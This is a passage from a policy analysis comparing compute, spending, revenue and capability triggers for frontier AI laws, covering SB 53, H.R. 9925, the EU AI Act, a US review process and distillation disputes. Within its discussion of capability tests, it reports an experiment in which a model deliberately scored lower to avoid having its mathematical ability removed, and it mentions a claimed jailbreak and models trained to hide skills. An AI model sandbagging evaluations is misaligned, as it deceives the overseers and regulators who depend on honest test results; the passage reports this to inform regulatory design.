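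Ball and Ramakrishnan then argue that legal definitions based on models become outdated quickly. They point out that synthetic data and reinforcement learning already complicate compute accounting, and they expect harder problems. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, lawmakers would have to decide whether all that computing counts as training. If a covered model invents a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a second model below the threshold, they would have to decide whether the law should cover the second model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but expect the answers to be technical, to differ between states and to need constant revision.

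Even "new model" is hard to define when developers keep adjusting and combining old ones. A law based on companies could avoid this problem by requiring covered developers to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found in anything they are training, storing or selling.

Companies, by contrast, change slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier and think legislators with no technical training can keep track of them. A high spending threshold would also spare start-ups and let a regulator with few experts focus on the firms that matter most.

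They take financial regulation as their precedent. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines are regulated product by product, because a change in the manufacturer's procedures does not usually make a pill that has already left the factory more dangerous. They think AI developers are more like banks, since a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring.

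The argument is more persuasive about what duties the law should impose than about what should trigger them. If risk comes from a developer's conduct as a whole, the law should require the developer to report on security, internal use and governance. But a law can also use a compute threshold to decide which developers have those duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and call the combination a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 roughly follows this approach. Training one large model brings a company under the law, and if its revenue is high enough, it must publish how it governs itself and protects its model weights.

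The case for a spending trigger therefore rests mainly on the claim that it will go out of date more slowly. That is probably true for the leading companies, which are likely to keep spending more than $1 billion a year however they train their models. But the law would still have to define which spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause counts only research meant to produce broad abilities comparable to typical human cognition or better, and a company's lawyers could argue about that definition as much as they could about synthetic data.

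A spending test also doesn't cover dangerous models from developers that spend little. If the dollar cost of a given capability falls about 15-fold a year, as the working estimates in the previous section imply, then one year after a capability cost $1 billion to develop, it could cost about $70 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the general point and admit they have no very good answer to it. They suggest separate rules if the number of smaller firms involved is manageable, and heavy investment in protecting infrastructure if there are too many to regulate.

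### Revenue and danger

One objection to a revenue test is that it measures ability to pay. Two laboratories could train identical models and have different legal obligations because one has more customers.

This is less of a problem when revenue only determines the higher tier. The compute threshold has already singled out the developers that might be dangerous, and it is reasonable to require more of those that can afford more. Revenue also loosely indicates reach, because a company with $500 million in AI sales has many customers who would be affected if its model failed. But a developer that gives its model away may have millions of users and no revenue.

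SB 53's revenue test is most likely to exempt developers from reporting on internal use when their work is hardest to see from outside. Only large frontier developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and these summaries are the only routine report on that use. A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself has fewer sales than one that releases it, so it is less likely to reach the revenue threshold and have to send them.

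One advantage of a revenue test is that revenue is expensive to manipulate. To stay below California's threshold by changing its real business, a company would have to turn away customers, and few would give up hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid writing a framework. The federal threshold of $50 million over three years is easier to stay below, because a laboratory with patient investors could delay its first product for a while and lose little.

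### What accountants can change

A company's reported spending on AI depends partly on its accounting. If it buys $3 billion worth of research chips in one year and spreads the cost over five, its accounts would show $600 million a year, which is below a $1 billion threshold for annual research spending. Anthropic's 2025 suggestion avoided this by listing capital spending as an alternative to research spending. The 2026 version mentions only research and development.

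H.R. 9925 counts amounts "paid or incurred" whether the company treats them as an immediate expense or as an investment to write off over time, so the $3 billion would count when the company bought the chips. Oddly, the purchase would drop out of the total three years later, even if the chips were still training models.

The bill leaves more room for argument over what a payment was for. If a company spends $2 billion on a data centre and uses 40% of it for training and 60% for serving customers, $800 million counts toward the $1 billion threshold. If the company reports the training share as 50%, it meets the threshold. The true share may change from week to week. Salaries are similarly hard to divide when engineers work on both research and products.

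Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a more deliberate kind of evasion, in which a developer divides its research spending among several companies so that none crosses the threshold. They argue that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, including common-control tests in banking and the integrated enterprise test in labour law. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies are at the frontier. Their argument is convincing for sham subsidiaries, but less so for dividing a data centre's costs, which an honest company could justify doing in several ways.

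Revenue is easier to audit but also ambiguous, because neither SB 53 nor H.R. 9925 makes clear whether it includes interest. This matters a great deal for laboratories with no products, since a company that has raised billions earns interest on the money. Company accounts usually list interest separately from sales, but some tax rules include it in gross receipts. At 4% interest, savings of about $420 million would earn enough over three years to reach the federal revenue threshold. Reaching California's would take $12.5 billion.

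### Four hard cases

The differences are easiest to see in developers that are not typical AI companies. The figures below are invented, and each developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Status and duties under SB 53 | Status and duties under H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that has spent $4 billion in three years, with no sales | Ordinary frontier developer: incident reports, and a basic model report if it releases the model | Ordinary frontier developer: incident reports, and a model report if it releases the model |
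| Conglomerate with $40 billion in annual revenue and $450 million in AI spending over three years | Large: framework, full model reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Ordinary: model and incident reports |
| University with $3 billion in annual income and little AI spending | Large if its income counts as gross revenue, with the same duties as the conglomerate | Ordinary: model and incident reports |
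| State-funded laboratory that receives and spends $2 billion in three years | Ordinary if the funding is not revenue; large if it is | Ordinary if the funding is not revenue; large if it is, with a framework, audits and registration |

#### The laboratory without revenue

This laboratory has spent four times the federal spending threshold, but it stays in the lowest tier because H.R. 9925 also requires revenue. If it only uses its model internally, neither H.R. 9925 nor California law requires it to publish a model report. California would require it to report critical safety incidents and would prohibit it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliating against safety staff who report dangers. If it hid an incident, the fine in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* would not apply because of its tier.

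H.R. 9925 would be stricter about the duties that remain. The laboratory would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and would be subject to the bill's daily fines. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend its work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, because that power would cover frontier developers of any size. But the Secretary would first have to learn of the risk without a published framework or regular internal-use summaries from the laboratory.

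Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cover this laboratory in full if its research spending passed $1 billion in a year, as would Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause. Congress could make H.R. 9925 do the same by changing "both" to "either", but the bill would then also cover every frontier developer with $50 million in revenue. Dropping the revenue condition from the large tier would be a neater fix, since a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford to write a framework.

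#### The conglomerate

California's law covers the conglomerate because of sales unrelated to AI. If its model is unremarkable, this is over-coverage, but not an extreme case, because the company did train a model above 10^26 operations and, with $40 billion in revenue, can afford to comply. H.R. 9925 leaves it in the lower tier because its AI spending is less than half the threshold. But the bill counts spending on every kind of AI, so a conglomerate that also spent $200 million a year on factory robots and recommendation systems could cross the threshold without spending any more on its frontier model.

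#### The university

Few universities could perform 10^26 operations without donated computing or an outside partner. In testimony on SB 53 recorded by CalMatters, Teri Olle, a supporter of the bill, said Stanford had 300 specialised AI chips and Microsoft had 1.8 million. If all 300 of Stanford's chips were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they would take about 27 years to perform that many operations.

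A large research university can take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and California's SB 53 has no academic exemption like New York's. If such a university managed a large enough training run, it could therefore count as a large frontier developer under SB 53's revenue test, while a private laboratory with $4 billion to spend and no sales would not. Under H.R. 9925, the university would stay in the lower tier, partly because donated computing is not money it "paid or incurred".

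#### The state-funded laboratory

For a government-funded laboratory, the form of the funding matters more than the amount. If a government pays a private company $2 billion over three years to run an AI laboratory, the contract payments appear to be revenue. They average $667 million a year, which would put the laboratory in California's upper tier, and its spending would also make it large under H.R. 9925. If the same money arrives as a grant or a direct budget allocation, the laboratory may have no revenue under either text.

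It is unclear whether these laws cover government laboratories at all. SB 53 applies to a "person" and does not specify whether that includes a public body. H.R. 9925 covers entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and a government laboratory that never offers its model to anyone could argue that it does not operate in such commerce. Both texts also exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A federal contractor that qualifies as a large frontier developer could therefore have less to disclose than a commercial company with the same model.

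## Capability tests and designation by regulators

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. It is more closely tied to the harm that lawmakers fear than compute or revenue is, but it is the hardest of the three to write into law. Someone must decide which abilities count, how to test for them and what level is too high.

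Governments have given those decisions to different people.

| Form of trigger | Who decides that a model qualifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory standard | The provider, by comparing its model with a level of ability set in law | The EU's "high-impact capabilities" |
| Designation | An official, one model at a time | The European Commission's power below 10^25 operations; the US review of "covered frontier models" |
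| Developer threshold | The developer, under its own safety framework | OpenAI's risk levels for hacking ability |

### A European standard without a test

Under the AI Act, providers should use suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, to judge whether a model is as capable as the most advanced models, and the Commission can specify those tools in secondary legislation. The Commission had not done so when it published its guidelines in July 2025, so classification depended almost entirely on the 10^25 FLOP presumption.

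The odd result is that the provider of an efficient model can face the heavier duties without having to notify the European Commission. Suppose a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations is as good as the leading ones. The Commission's guidelines classify a model from the moment it has high-impact capabilities, so the heavier duties already apply. But the duty to notify arises only when a model crosses a compute threshold, and this one has not. The provider would have to conclude, without an official test, that its model was among the best in the world. In a plain-language summary of the rules, the Commission even labels the whole capability test the "compute threshold condition".

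The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, set up a pool of experts to advise on which models are general-purpose and which have systemic risk. The guidelines drew on the experts' advice, but their practical tests use compute and, for the lower tier, the type of output. They set no benchmark threshold. A footnote leaves open the use of benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and the Commission promises to keep looking for measures that small developers could apply easily.

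### Designation below 10^25

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts created by the AI Act. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. An alert does not bind the Commission, which makes its own decision using the criteria in Annex XIII.

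| Annex XIII criterion | What the Commission looks at |
|---|---|
| Size | Number of parameters |
| Data | Quality or size of the training dataset |
| Compute | Training operations, or a combination of estimated cost, time and energy |
| Inputs and outputs | Text, images and so on, including special types such as biological sequences |
| Tested ability | Benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use |
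| Market reach | Presumed high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access |
| End users | Number of registered end users |

The annex doesn't weight its seven criteria or set a passing score. Only one criterion directly concerns what the model can do, and the first three concern inputs to training. The Commission could therefore designate a model partly because it has many users.

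The 10,000-user presumption establishes only that a model has high reach. The Commission must still decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This step matters because the EU has more than 30 million businesses, and a writing assistant with unremarkable capabilities could reach 10,000 of them. The count also misses freely downloadable models. Someone who copies a model's weights to a private server does not register with anyone, so a model could be in use across Europe and have no registered users.

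Narrow biological models fall outside the Act, so the criterion's inclusion of biological sequences can be relevant only to a general-purpose model that also handles DNA or proteins.

A designated provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider should have the same rights to a hearing and to see the file as one contesting the 10^25 presumption, because the guidelines base those rights on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers any individual decision that would harm the person concerned. The provider can ask for the six-monthly reassessment and can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

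The Commission is not publicly known to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP. The scientific panel is so new that the lack of designations may not mean much yet. But without a known example, nobody knows how much evidence the Commission would want or how long a designation would take.

### Thresholds that developers write themselves

The big AI developers already use capability triggers internally. A developer's safety framework typically names a dangerous ability, describes one or more levels of it, and lists the safeguards the company must have when a model reaches each level. In 2026, OpenAI released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity risk threshold, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

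The American state laws require large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so crossing one of these thresholds has legal consequences. But crossing one does not by itself require the developer to notify officials, who may learn of it only from the next routine report.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would close that gap. Each framework would have to express its thresholds as model behaviour or test results, and state at what point the developer notifies the federal government. A developer's own threshold would then trigger a duty to disclose. These requirements would apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

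The developer is in some ways the best party to apply a capability test. It has the model months before anyone else, and the staff who know how to get the most out of it. But it has the most to lose from a bad result. If developers choose their own thresholds, two companies could find the same hacking ability in their models and only one would have to act. ARI objects that developers can revise their commitments whenever they like, and proposes federal minimum standards that the regulator could raise but never lower.

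Even a developer with full access may not know whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out. A statute could likewise require notice once a developer can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. That would produce more false alarms, but these would do little harm if the developer only had to send a report.

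### The White House review

In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would deal with the government before releasing frontier models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a process in which national security officials build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model meets the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", which include operators of critical infrastructure.

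Under the order, the government requests the model itself, so officials can test it instead of relying on the developer's account. In that respect the order goes further than any state disclosure law. But it contains no public definition of a covered frontier model. IAPS, a think tank, pointed out in June that the order does not specify the factors behind the decision or how much of the assessment the public will see.

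The August framework's definition covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to people briefed on it who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026). It does not make clear what "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" means. It also excludes open models entirely, which is hard to justify on grounds of capability, since a downloadable model that can hack as well as a closed one is at least as dangerous.

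Officials have also kept the text private, letting companies read the final version at a meeting in early August but not photograph or scan it. One person told Axios in September that the government's definition in effect told companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

Critics from different political camps object to this. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public will not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Smaller laboratories also have a commercial worry, and Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets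 the standard and rules on who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

The White House's public answer does not explain how officials choose models. Asked in September, a White House official told Axios that the administration "continues to work with industry stakeholders on the implementation of the framework". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The public also cannot easily infer the standard from results, because administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo.

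The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a list of the attacks that most worry the NSA could help attackers. These reasons justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the definition, the procedure or the grounds of appeal. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, though the government has not published it.

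### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 letter

Ten days after the order, the administration restricted two Anthropic models without invoking the order. They were Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to supply either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that date. The restriction included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night, which it said was the only way to be sure of complying.

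The two sides described the cause differently. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. Officials had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the other company as Amazon and the model as Fable 5.

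Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws. In a demonstration, this had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

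The government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards that blocked more cybersecurity queries. Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. In the meantime, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

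The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of export controls of this kind, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the export regulations fit the case poorly. Officials might instead have placed the models in a listed category of controlled goods, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the category for model weights. The June order could not provide a legal basis either, because it expressly creates no licensing system. An article at Just Security argues that a mandatory licensing system would need existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress.

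If Anthropic's account is right, the action was also inconsistent, because a standard based on capability would have covered GPT-5.5 too. Anthropic has an interest in making the finding sound trivial, and officials may have had intelligence they could not share. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the government published neither its evidence nor the standard it applied.

The episode also shows why a trigger should keep capability separate from safeguards. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic mainly changed which requests it blocked. Fable 5 would have had the same status on both dates under the European approach, which ignores safeguards when classifying a model. That rule is better for disclosure because a regulator needs to know about a dangerous ability even when the safeguards work. It is reasonable to consider safeguards too when deciding whether to release a model.

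### Is capability the right measure?

The argument for capability tests is that people would be harmed by what a model does, and the number of operations used to train it is only a clue to that. A good capability test would cover an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations that could attack a power grid, and exclude an inefficient one trained with 2 × 10^26 that could not. If regulators could easily determine a model's dangerous abilities before training began, they would have little reason to use any other kind of threshold.

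Before a regulator can test a model, it has to know that the model exists and get access to it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, Khan (2026) writes that the American government lacks access to models, the latest testing methods and the developers' own specialists. There is also no agreed way to measure the capabilities behind some of the risks that worry people most, such as loss of control.

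European officials have stronger powers, but these are poorly suited to designating models. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a model to investigate systemic risk, but as worded, that ground covers only models already classified as having such risk. For a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Office would have to rely on its power to check compliance with the basic duties, or test the model as an ordinary customer could.

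Designation by regulators is a reasonable way to cover efficient models that compute thresholds miss, provided that the government can tolerate learning about them after release. Once a developer releases a model, a regulator can buy access or download the weights to test it without asking permission. This doesn't work for models that a company doesn't release.

A capability test can give a final result only after the model is trained, which is too late to affect how the developer trained it or protected it during training. The American review happens even later. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. By then, a company's own staff may have been using the model for months. A government tester can also run out of time. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not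 block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up.

A model may score low on a capability test only because the testers didn't try hard enough. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a difficult attack on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. Scores also depend on the tools and token budget the model is given, as the Lyptus hacking tests showed. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the budget as well as the score.

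A capability threshold would also need a lot of test questions. If a law covered any model that could solve half of a set of 40 hacking tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% would usually score somewhere between 35% and 65%. With 400 tasks the range narrows to 45–55%, but realistic tasks are expensive to write and lose their value once they leak into training data.

A model may also perform below its ability in a test. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer arithmetic questions correctly after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove its mathematical ability. The set-up was artificial, but a capability threshold creates a similar situation, because a high score has consequences for both the model and its developer. A developer could also train a model to hide a skill. Testers can often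 bring out a hidden ability by briefly training the model on the task, but for a closed model they would need much deeper access than a customer has.

These problems are good reasons not to use capability as the entry trigger, and those who favour capability thresholds in principle mostly accept this. ARI starts with compute and spending and wants the regulator to adopt a workable capability definition "in time". Anthropic takes a similar approach in its 2026 framework and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

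For models above the compute threshold, testing in stages would address much of the delay. The developer would give notice of a large training run and then test partly trained versions. Government testers would examine the model before staff began to use it widely and again before release. An article at Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger, whether a published number or a classified assessment, also needs a way to detect material changes after training. Otherwise a model could pass its test and later gain a dangerous skill from fine-tuning.

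### Limits on discretion

Designation gives officials much more room for favouritism than a compute threshold does, because a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds the threshold whoever trained it. An official with the power to designate could go easy on a politically friendly company or punish a hostile one, and a vague standard makes either hard to prove. Anthropic was already in a public dispute with the Pentagon when the Commerce letter arrived. That does not show that the letter was retaliation, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dispel.

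Anthropic suggests several limits on the agency that would enforce its proposed framework. The agency might act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than on its own assessment of danger. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get fast review in court. The Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, but leave the final decision to government agencies. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

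The main advantage of designation is that it can deal with models nobody foresaw. The more exactly a statute lists the grounds for action, the more designation resembles a fixed threshold and the weaker this advantage becomes. How tight the limits should be depends on the consequences of the decision, and an official can reasonably have more freedom to demand information than to take a model off the market. A developer wrongly designated under the AI Act has to assess risks and report to the Commission until it gets the decision reversed, whereas Anthropic lost its newest products for 18 days.

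In an emergency, ARI's proposal would let named senior officials immediately stop a developer's work or recall a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government petitioned a court to extend it. Under that rule, the 12 June letter would have expired on 15 June unless the administration had gone to court, where it would have needed substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

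## Distilled, efficient and modified models

A capable model can stay below a compute threshold because its developer trained it from scratch very efficiently, trained it on the outputs of a stronger model, or started from a model that another company had already trained. Developers often combine these methods, but the laws count the compute differently for each one.

### Efficient training from scratch

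The Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed enough about Kimi K2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from July 2025, for outsiders to work out its training compute. K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

That is less than a third of the European threshold and 3% of the American one. On H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, that much compute would cost about $4 million. The compute figure excludes post-training, but Moonshot would have had to use more than twice as much compute for post-training as for pretraining to reach the European threshold of 10^25.

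Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, appeared on 17 July 2026. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that it immediately ranked first on Frontend Code Arena, a leaderboard for programming web interfaces. No open model had previously beaten all the closed models on that leaderboard. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and each token passes through 16 of its 896 experts.

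Those details allow a rough estimate of K3's compute. Sixteen experts would hold about 50 billion parameters, and the layers that every token passes through might add another 50 billion. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said that a new training method made 20 trillion tokens of data as useful as 40 trillion. If K3 trained on about 20 trillion tokens, pretraining took between 6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so K3 could be on either side of the European threshold. Pretraining would have needed more than 160 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26, so it very probably fell well short, though reinforcement learning could have added a lot to the total.

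K3's ranking on a programming leaderboard shows that a model can lead the field in a commercially important skill without an enormous pretraining run. The leaderboard doesn't measure catastrophic capability, though, and K3 may be weaker at other tasks. Moonshot says K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2's. With a gain of that size, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 4 × 10^25.

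### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the selected token alone. Outsiders usually get only the text. The most useful text is often the teacher's written reasoning, because the student can then learn from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error.

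Distillation is mostly uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published an unusually clear measurement of how much ability distillation transfers. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on them. The fine-tuned model averaged 72.6% on a hard American mathematics exam, compared with R1's 79.8%. An Alibaba model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples scored 47%.

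This transfer took very little compute. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. Alibaba's pretraining had taken roughly 3.5 × 10^24, over 2,000 times as many.

The result comes from a 30-question exam in a subject where written solutions are especially useful for teaching, so it may not hold for skills such as running a long cyberattack. DeepSeek also thought surpassing the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

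Neither the European nor the American rules clearly add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, and the European Commission expressly excludes it. Counting it would be hard because a teacher may have thousands of students, its owner may keep its compute secret, and so much AI-written text is now online that almost every new model is trained partly on older models' output. But leaving it out means that a student can have most of a frontier model's skill in some subject while its legally counted compute is only a tiny fraction of the frontier model's.

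The Commission does count the operations used to *run* the teacher, if the resulting data stay private. This would add little even in the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has alleged. The company attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Suppose each answer had 5,000 tokens and the teacher used 100 billion parameters per token. Generating all the answers would take about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, and training a student the size of Kimi K2 on them would take about as many. Together, they would come to about 3% of the European threshold.

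### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made its first large accusation in February, when it said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

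On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about Chinese distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They dated the activity to at least late 2024 and wrote that it was "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The advisory named six companies. OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

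China's Foreign Ministry called the US government's claims unfounded. The Commerce Ministry went further and defended distillation itself, according to the state-run Global Times. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

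Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the sharpest argument about distillation. In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built a special platform to distill American models on a large scale. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reports the claim that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5 to build K3. Huang had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new design. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that other researchers said the American claim lacked evidence.

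Because of the June suspension, customers had had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in post-training, but it could hardly have built the whole model from them. 李 reports that even Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for regulating companies rather than models and now works at OpenAI, conceded while criticising K3 that distillation could not account for its performance.

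Distillation may still have been important to K3 and other Chinese models. Anthropic's figures count exchanges, not how much a student model learned from them. The companies themselves may value the technique. ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

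Anthropic's countermeasures may provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. In October, the company said early results showed its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, EconoTimes reports. If Chinese laboratories keep up their pace anyway, distillation probably mattered less than officials in Washington think.

Congress has mostly treated distillation as a theft problem. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced a bill against "model theft", and the US Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) targets extraction by foreign adversaries. For disclosure, a distilled model's capabilities matter more than who owned the teacher model it was trained from. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a distilled model may keep the teacher's capabilities but lose its safeguards. If so, the distilled model could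 need testing more than the teacher did.

### New York's abandoned distillation clause

New York once tried to cover distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, and if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. That cost was calculated for the student's final training run at average American cloud prices. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could cover models trained with less than a twenty-fifth of the usual 10^26 threshold. A distilled model with Kimi K2's pretraining compute would have been just below the $5 million threshold.

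The clause would have covered far fewer developers than that suggests, because the act's duties applied only to a "large developer". To be one, a company had to have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling Claude would have produced a frontier model, but it would have had no reporting duties unless its total spending on such models passed $100 million. In practice, the clause mainly covered the smaller versions that the largest American developers make of their own models.

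The definition of distillation had gaps too. It required the student model to be smaller than the teacher, with "similar or equivalent capabilities", and covered only supervised learning, in which the student learns to reproduce given answers. A developer could have avoided it by training a student larger than the teacher, or perhaps by having the teacher grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. To enforce it, regulators would also have needed to know which teacher the developer had used. Ansari points out that regulators have no independent way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a compute threshold.

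Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed the distillation clause. New York lost little protection, because the clause would have covered few distillers. A useful replacement would have to drop the $100 million condition, and lawmakers would then have to decide how many small companies to cover.

### Modifying another company's model

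Thousands of companies adapt models they did not train, and regulators don't want a safety report from each. The European Commission therefore treats anyone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute is an indicator of such a change.

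For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, about the same as Kimi K2, the one-third mark is 10^24. A company that fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10^23 operations remains a user of it, while one that uses 1.2 × 10^24 becomes a provider. The new provider must document its changes, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for them, but it doesn't have to account for the original training. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

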